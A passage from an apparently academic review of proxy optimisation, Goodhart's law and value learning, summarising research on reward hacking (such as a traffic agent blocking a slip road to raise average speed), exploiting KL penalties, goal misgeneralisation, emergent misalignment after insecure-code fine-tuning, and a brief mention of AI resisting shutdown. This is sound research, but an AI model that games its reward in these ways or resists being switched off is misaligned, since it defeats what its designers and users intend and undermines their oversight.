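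Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. One is to require the system to keep the omitted attributes constant. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy matches true utility while those attributes stay constant. The other is for people to keep changing the proxy. Suppose a life starts at (1, 3, 8) and each feature contributes its square root. An extra unit adds the most value in the first feature and the least in the third, so people tell the system to trade only between the first and third, which gives (4.5, 3, 4.5). Repeating the process leads to (4, 4, 4). In their model, this method always converges to the best possible state.

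### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It does not guarantee harm, because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. It also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail with such functions too.

Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. Utility is $x + y$, and the resources available require that

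$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total utility of 6.64. A system that maximises only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started at (2, 2). In the second case, optimising the proxy was better than doing nothing.

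Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot reach any of these states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so people could accept it without believing that numbers can measure value.

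Cluster concepts complicate this, because none of their features is required. Suppose a life is good if at least three of health, friendship, freedom and pleasure are at 2 or above, and there are 12 units to divide among them. The current life is (3, 3, 3, 3). Actual Balance does not hold, because a life can lose any one feature completely and still be good. But a system that maximises health alone produces (12, 0, 0, 0), which is not a good life. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

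In the same example, a system that maximises the smallest of health, friendship and freedom chooses (4, 4, 4, 0), which is still a good life, whereas one that maximises their sum might choose (12, 0, 0, 0) again. A proxy for a cluster concept can therefore leave something out and still select good outcomes if it includes enough features and does not let one of them substitute for all the others.

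Neth doubts that changing the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest would work in practice. People would need to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every stage, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests "chill optimization", which means stopping when things start getting worse, trying to construct a better proxy, and repeating. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. That can still be hard to know, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

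### Proxies that mention every feature

A learned model of human values is more likely to give some features the wrong weight, or to misjudge unusual combinations of them, than to ignore any feature completely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such mistakes can be just as harmful. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it to the limit drives human value to its minimum, whatever method the system uses.

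In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. If the agent agreed with people about the first three settings but valued the crash at 1, it would cause the crash despite being right about three-quarters of the settings.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people give no state a perfect score of 1, a test must rule out every disagreement to exclude all catastrophic proxies. The requirement is less strict when some states are perfect. Suppose there are 100 states, 30 of them perfect, and people assign at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must then score at least 31 states incorrectly. If it scored even one perfect state correctly, that state would have the highest possible score, and the agent might choose it.

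This gives some hope for cluster concepts, since people may consider many different lives fully good. But a proxy can be dangerous without being catastrophic in this sense. If it is wrong about a single state, it could give a disaster the same top score as the 30 perfect states, and the agent might pick the disaster. On the other hand, the theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They do not establish how likely training is to produce one.

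*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting the bits of information that a proxy contains about what people want. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe. But it also proves that, under mild conditions, however few bits people provide, some proxy leads to better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

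### Errors with heavy tails

The friendship example assumed that extreme deviations are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they are more common. The paper writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Normal distributions have light tails.

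For example, suppose the true value of a plan is standard normal. Its error is independent of its value, is at least 1, and exceeds any $x > 1$ with probability $1/x^3$. The error is above 10 for one plan in a thousand, while true value is above 10 for fewer than one plan in $10^{23}$. So almost every plan that scores above 10 does so because of error.

| Plans the system accepts | Average true value with heavy-tailed error | Average true value with standard normal error |
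|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 10 | about 0.3 | about 5 |
| Scores above 100 | about 0.03 | about 50 |

With heavy-tailed error, some selection helps, and plans scoring above 3 have an average true value of about 1.3. Selecting harder loses this benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, raising the threshold eventually returns average true value to what it would be with no selection. They point out that selecting plans above a threshold could describe a satisficer that picks at random from the acceptable plans, so a satisficer with a very high threshold would have the same problem.

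Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's behaviour departs from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely with heavy-tailed rewards. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can copy the original model almost all the time and very occasionally choose an action with an enormous error. In the example above, suppose the policy picks plans with an error above 1,000 one time in 100. This raises the average score by about 15 without improving the plans' true value, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. Picking plans with an error above a million one time in 100,000 produces the same increase, again without improving the plans' true value, for a divergence of only about 0.0003.

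Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring text they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13, and it would have increased the average reward by only about 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, so these results do not rule out rare extreme errors.

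Selecting for a high proxy score can fail even when the error has light tails, if the error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad outcomes but has large random errors about middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling outcomes, so selecting for them achieves nothing, even though the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value. Other researchers had found that true quality eventually falls when training pushes a reward model's score too high, and Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is the likely reason.

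El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The table above shows the weak version. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows how dependence between the goal and the error can produce the strong version. In one of its examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest, so optimising the proxy drives the goal to zero. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so considering the tail alone would be misleading.

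A learned cluster concept is likely to have errors that depend on the features themselves. For example, suppose people care about whichever of friendship and pleasure is lower, but a system adds the two together. Its largest errors will be about lives with much more of one than the other. Raising one feature at the other's expense can then increase the system's score for a life while making that life worse.

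### Normal conditions as a reference policy

These models need some way to describe the circumstances in which a proxy is reliable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide one. They start with a reference policy, such as the way people normally drive. Its occupancy measure, $\mu_0$, records how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. A proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ is then $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if

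$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

where $\tilde{m}$ and $m$ are the two rewards' averages under the reference policy and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the situations that the reference policy produces. Those situations are the proxy's normal conditions. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

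The definition suits value learning because any learner that predicts well on ordinary cases meets it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's average squared error is at most 5% of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least 0.95. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for an $r$-correlated proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

In their traffic simulation, the true aim is to keep journeys short, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a system that maximises average speed blocks the slip road by stopping its cars there. Traffic on the motorway speeds up because nobody can join, while the drivers behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

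Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a new policy $\pi$ can do. Write $\Delta$ for the increase in average true reward over the reference policy, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ for the increase in average proxy reward. Then

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde{\Delta}}{\tilde{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's occupancy measure differs from the reference policy's. It is zero if the two are the same, and it grows quickly as the new policy spends more time in situations that were rare under the reference policy. The bound applies only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy also enters.

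In the first example, suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8, and the system picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $p$ of ordinary options, as agents called quantilizers do. Then $\chi^2 = 1/p - 1$. The table gives gains in standard deviations for a normally distributed proxy.

| Share of options | Proxy gain | True gain if both are jointly normal | True gain the bound guarantees |
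|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Best fifth | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Best tenth | 1.76 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 2.13 | −4.13 |

When only the best hundredth is selected, the correlation no longer guarantees any improvement, and the bound allows a serious loss. For the best billionth, the lower bound is about −24,000. The mild result in the friendship example therefore depended on the bell curve as well as the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 across ordinary cases gives very little information about whether something unusual happens at the extremes.

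In the budget example, the correlation is perfect, so $r = 1$ and the penalty disappears. A system that can choose only among the four observed lives can safely maximise health, and will pick (4, 4, 4). But the bound does not cover (12, 0, 0), because nobody in the data lived that way.

### A penalty for leaving normal conditions

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

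$$\tilde{\Delta} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde{\sigma}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. Unlike the usual penalty on language models, it compares the situations that the policies lead to rather than the actions they choose, and it penalises rare situations much more heavily than KL divergence does.

The first difference matters when small changes accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a system that gives insulin to diabetic patients and whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patients' blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that none of a large family of penalties based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

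They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. In each, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising it without a penalty produced reward hacking. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. Both penalties in the table use $\chi^2$.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
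| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions |

The two penalties are equivalent for the language model because it gives a single answer to each prompt. In this setting, the $\chi^2$ penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, which scored 16.81. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it too.

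These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each setting. A designer who could not observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and a poor choice can greatly reduce the reward. In the traffic simulation, using a quarter of the best strength lowered the median reward from −1.15 to −54.35.

The method also misses some possible improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where another policy is better by both measures but the bound never rises above zero, so a system relying on it would have no reason to change anything. And if the reference policy is what people do now, the bound can never justify doing something entirely new, however good.

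*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that trains the system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound than the earlier one. For example, if a proxy scores half of all ordinary actions +1 and the other half −1, its correlation with the true reward is 0.8, and the system chooses at random among the actions scored +1, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of 0.5 standard deviations. The new bound guarantees 0.8, which is the exact gain. In five test environments, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier method.

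This approach has the same difficulty outside normal conditions. If the reference policy never enters a situation, the correlation places no limit on how bad that situation could be. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This restricts the worst case and lets people see which features it depends on. But a weighted sum of friendship and pleasure cannot express a rule that takes the lower of the two, so designers would have to know that rule in advance and include the minimum as a feature.

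## Experiments on what models learn when features co-occur

The mathematical results cover what happens once a system has a proxy, but not which proxy a learner will acquire when several fit its training data equally well. Researchers can find out by training a model on cases where features co-occur and testing it on cases where they occur separately.

### A coin that was always on the right

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in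 which an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and this small difference may only reflect better avoidance of obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the agent learns.

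A few training examples that break the correlation help a great deal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Separating the features of a good life would be harder than moving a coin, because designers would need examples of pleasure without friendship and judgements about those examples that they trusted.

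### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to language models. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned what the patient values will recommend doctors of any specialty who explain things well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

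The benchmark ties a "deep" value to a "shallow" feature. The deep values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and avoiding harm, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. The shallow features are stylistic, such as formal or informal address. Ashkinaze and colleagues generated candidate features with a language model and kept 20 pairs that human raters considered shallow, widely applicable and roughly neutral.

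In a typical trial, a user repeatedly chooses a formal AI agent that avoids harm over an informal one that puts justice first. The test question then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user will choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. The model's deep value generalisation rate is the share of questions on which it predicts that the user will stick with the value. A model that follows only the value scores 1, one that follows only the style scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5.

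Each model answered 12,000 test questions, ten for each of 400 combinations of values, styles and settings with 5, 20 and 40 earlier choices in the prompt. On average, the nine models followed the deep value 30% of the time and the style 70% of the time. All nine followed the deep value less than half the time. The table also includes results for prompts that asked the models to reason step by step or told them explicitly to generalise the deep value.

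| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
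| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall. In five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one scored higher in three, and the average difference was 0.07. Adding examples made almost no difference, with rates staying between 0.30 and 0.31. The rate varied more between values. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Reasoning step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the models' reasoning focused on the style.

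Style predicts the user's choices in the examples as well as the value does, so the examples alone don't make the value the right answer. The reason to follow the value is that people usually care more about avoiding harm than about formal address. In one check, participants who knew which value a user preferred picked the matching option in 91% of 200 trials. But they did not have to infer the value from earlier choices, so this result can't be compared directly with 0.30. The models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied. Their difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices.

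The experiment is deliberately a worst case. In real data, values and style are imperfectly linked, so a learner would see some exceptions, like the randomly placed coins. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, with no further training, and they date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for the much stronger models of late 2026. The main limitation for the cluster view is that the benchmark separates a value from something that is clearly not part of it. A closer test would show a user choosing options that offer both friendship and pleasure, then make the user choose between them.

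### Emergent misalignment and the persona selection model

In other experiments, researchers train a model on one trait and look for changes in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

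A popular explanation is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out in 2026. On this account, a model learns from its initial training text to imitate many different characters, and later training makes some of them more likely than others:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona})$$

Suppose a model starts out 99% likely to play a helpful assistant and 1% likely to play a malicious one, and that the malicious one is ten times as likely to write insecure code without saying so. After three examples of such code, the model is about 91% likely to play the malicious assistant, so it is also more likely to express that assistant's views on dictators. In a security course, both assistants would write the code, so the examples wouldn't change the odds.

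The 2026 study looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. It found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were common to bad training data from four unrelated domains and were present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the traits share a cause within that model, because manipulating the directions changed the traits together.

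Models that behave harmfully after fine-tuning usually also describe themselves as misaligned, but not always. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned. A developer who relied on self-description to predict behaviour would misjudge the second group.

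*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. Erosion could explain why bad behaviour spreads beyond code. It less easily explains the security course result, because the code was the same in both cases and only the apparent reason for writing it differed.

### Emergent alignment from four constitutions

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrow training on good behaviour can affect a model's behaviour more broadly, as narrow training on bad behaviour can. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model that they had first trained only to be helpful. After that training, it gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the dangerous requests in a standard set of 240.

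The experiment used four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. The consequentialist constitution requires the AI to judge actions by their results, and the deontological one by duties that hold whatever the results. The virtuous constitution requires it to pursue excellence in reasoning and judgement, and the subordinate one requires it to take its goals from humans. A second model repeatedly criticised and rewrote answers to dangerous requests using one constitution. Each version of Mistral then trained on 1,000 samples, half ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten ones.

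The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm in the broad condition, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow conditions. Del Pinal and colleagues removed anything about chemical and biological weapons from the harassment set, and anything about misinformation from the illegal-acts set, to test each model on a kind of harm missing from its safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

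| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Weapons, after harassment only | Misinformation, after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Before safety training, the figures for weapons and misinformation were 97.6% and 90.7%. After a model learned to refuse help with harassment, it also refused more than half of the requests about weapons. This could mean that it had acquired a good character, or only that it had learned to refuse requests that sound harmful. The measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

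Del Pinal and colleagues asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. The original model agreed with 61% of the utilitarian statements and 63% of the deontological ones. After broad consequentialist training, the figures were 82% and 13%. After deontological training on harassment alone, they were 35% and 96%. If training had only taught the models to refuse bad requests, it would not have shifted their answers in opposite directions.

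They summarise these changes by subtracting a model's average change on the other three outlooks from its change on its own:

$$V = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{others}} \Delta$$

The broad consequentialist model's agreement with its own outlook rose 21 points and its agreement with the others fell by an average of 28.1, so it scored 49.1. The broad deontological model gained nothing on its own outlook but scored 20.4 because its agreement with the others fell. The broad subordinate model scored 16.7 even though its agreement with deference to authority fell by 23 points, mostly because it hedged its answers. The virtuous model scored −0.4, but the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue items, which left little room for an increase.

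Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an ethical approach by how well it projects to unfamiliar cases, as well as by its results on familiar ones. These two criteria can rank approaches differently. The virtuous model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. They suspect that an approach projects well when the initial training text contains a clear and coherent character that matches it. They also worry about choosing the best constitution separately for each kind of harm, because nobody could predict which outlook the resulting model would apply to a new kind. Training on feedback from many people might already produce similar mixtures of outlooks.

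The argument for testing projection is sound whatever the explanation is. The evidence that each model acquired an ethical character is weaker. The rewritten answers gave reasons in the language of their theory. The deontological ones mentioned "inviolable dignity", and the consequentialist ones mentioned the wellbeing of everyone affected. A model could pick up this vocabulary and agree with statements that use it without acting differently when the theories conflict. The experiment also used only one small model and two narrow kinds of training.

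### Which traits move together

Two studies from October 2026 measured such side effects across many traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, one at a time in three open models. The typical effect on another trait was about a quarter as large as the effect on the targeted trait. Three groups of traits accounted for about half of the variation.

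If models inherited their bundles from human psychology, correlations between traits in people should predict these side effects, but they did so only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32. Training a model on examples of cooperation made it less agreeable and less caring towards users, and raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. The correlations in people predict the opposite. Perhaps the model had learned to go along with whatever anyone proposed. Training on some other traits that looked harmless also had bad side effects. For instance, training models to claim that they were sentient often made them more power-seeking.

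Hunter and colleagues see one of their results as a challenge to the strong form of the persona selection model. If training only selected a character, two ways of strengthening the same trait should have similar side effects. But the side effects of imitating examples correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for showing the trait. When two different models imitated the same examples, their side effects correlated more strongly, at 0.71. The training method therefore seems to matter in addition to any characters the model already contains.

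Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on single values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and tested them on 66. If a model supports a value in a fraction $a$ of conflicts before training and a larger fraction $a'$ afterwards, the side effect is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

For example, if training on humility raises a model's support for honesty from 60% to 80% of conflicts, it closes half of the remaining gap to 100%, so $G$ is 0.5. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the patterns of internal activity associated with acting on the two values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. So reading the definitions of values is not enough to tell which ones a model treats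 as related.

Those patterns also sorted a longer list of 266 values into four groups: relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values, the model kept more closely to sets with more similar internal patterns after the researchers inserted text into the conversation that violated those values. The correlation was moderate, at 0.43, but it gives developers a reason to consider whether the values they choose fit together.

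The models agreed closely about which values were similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts such agreement, but the models also learned from similar kinds of text, which alone could produce it.

A cluster of traits in a model is at best indirect evidence about human goods, because the mechanisms that Boyd thinks keep those goods together don't act on a language model. The model's traits may go together because writers describe them together. A novel's villain is often cruel, dishonest and hungry for power, and a model could learn that combination whether or not it is common among real people.

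Text partly reflects people's lives, so a model may well learn which good things usually occur together. It is less likely to learn when they would stop occurring together. For example, if a bliss drug went on sale, a model trained on earlier writing would still associate pleasure with friendship.

### Learning moral contexts from judgements

A system could instead learn directly from people's judgements and track where they change. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone. They gave different sets of scenarios to 101 people, who chose to blame, support or stay neutral about the person in each one. Their program then groups the scenarios for each action into "contexts" that drew similar judgements.

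For a scenario with a distribution of judgements $S$ and a context with an average distribution $C$, the program calculates the KL divergence

$$D = \sum_r S(r) \log \frac{S(r)}{C(r)}$$

where $r$ runs over the three possible judgements. If the closest context has a divergence below 0.12, the scenario joins it. Otherwise the program starts a new context, and it merges contexts that become too similar. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night. About 18% of participants blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The scenario joined a context where the figures were 8%, 33% and 59%, a divergence of about 0.06.

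A language model then lists concrete features of each context, such as an armed attacker or the victim's consent, and the program learns how much each feature matters. This lets the program place a new scenario in a context and predict the majority's judgement.

Morlat and colleagues report that the method matches the majority about 60% of the time, roughly double the rate of about 30% for language models simply asked for a verdict. The gain is smaller in their detailed results. The prompted models averaged about 44%, ranging from 31% to 64% depending on the model and the wording, and one model often failed to answer in the required form. The largest model, which always answered in that form, rose from about 45% to 59% with the method. Its score improved greatly on killing to protect but fell on both kinds of lying.

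The comparison also favours the clustering method, because it learned from the survey and the prompted models did not. A fairer test would train a single model on the same judgements. When Morlat and colleagues replaced their clustering with a standard algorithm, k-means, the groups matched the majority's judgements equally well, at about 90% on average before any prediction from features. Their own clustering is more stable and makes finer distinctions. For example, k-means often grouped scenarios that 40% of people condemned with scenarios that 80% condemned.

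The program is attractive for value learning because it can record that people condemn stealing in one set of circumstances and accept it in another, and show which features make the difference, rather than averaging over all its data. But it starts a new context only after people have judged the new scenario. Without their judgements, it has to assign even a very strange scenario to an existing context. Morlat and colleagues suggest that future versions should abstain, or ask people, when uncertain.

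### Rewording dilemmas for frontier models

Tests on the strongest recent models raise doubts about how firmly they hold any moral bundle. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine frontier models simulated tasks that each involved a dilemma. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site finds a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals spread. In the others, the model decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to answer a question about data policy or only link to a web page.

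Libert and colleagues wrote each dilemma in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. They expected a coherent model to give the same verdict under every wording, to shift in only one direction as severity rose, to avoid choosing at random, and to avoid an option that everyone involved considered worse. They did not treat either choice as correct. No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas, and success in one dilemma did not predict success in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points.

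They suggest that such systems are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. That goes too far, since both options in each dilemma were defensible by design, and people's answers about borderline cases also depend on how researchers word the question. But a model with no preference between the options would choose each about half the time under every wording. A difference of 99 points means that the model almost always chose one action under one wording and almost never under another, so the wording determined its choice.

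## Experiments on optimising hard for a learned concept

Once a model has learned a concept from examples, researchers can search for whatever it scores highest, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data. They have tried this with image classifiers, reward models, and the internal activity that represents a concept inside a language model.

### Images that maximise a classifier's score

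An image classifier estimates the probability that a picture shows a dog, a ship or some other object. To find out what it counts as most dog-like, a researcher can start with any image and repeatedly make small changes to its pixels that raise the "dog" score. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) points out that with an ordinary classifier, these changes are imperceptible and meaningless to people. A picture of a ship can therefore be classified as a dog with near certainty while still looking like a ship.

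Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust. For each training image, the training procedure looks for the small alteration that does most to mislead the classifier, and the classifier then learns to label the altered image correctly. With $\phi$ for the classifier's parameters and $L$ for its error, the aim is

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_\phi(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

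where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is an alteration no larger than $\epsilon$. A classifier trained this way cannot depend on faint patterns that a tiny change would erase.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) applied the same pixel-changing procedure to robust classifiers and got realistic pictures. A single classifier per dataset, trained only to label images, could generate images, fill in missing parts and sharpen blurry ones. The 2022 study used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise.

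Both kinds of classifier learned the same categories, but the same search produced meaningless changes with the ordinary classifier and recognisable objects with the other. The failure therefore came from what the ordinary classifier had learned, not from the concept of a dog. But a realistic picture of a dog is well within the conditions where the concept normally applies. These experiments show that a search against a good classifier can stay within those conditions, but they don't show what happens to the concept outside them.

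### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a language model against a learned reward model. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

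They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score, measured from the original model's average:

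$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality is highest when picking from about 1,400 answers, and picking from 200 billion is no better than taking one at random. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

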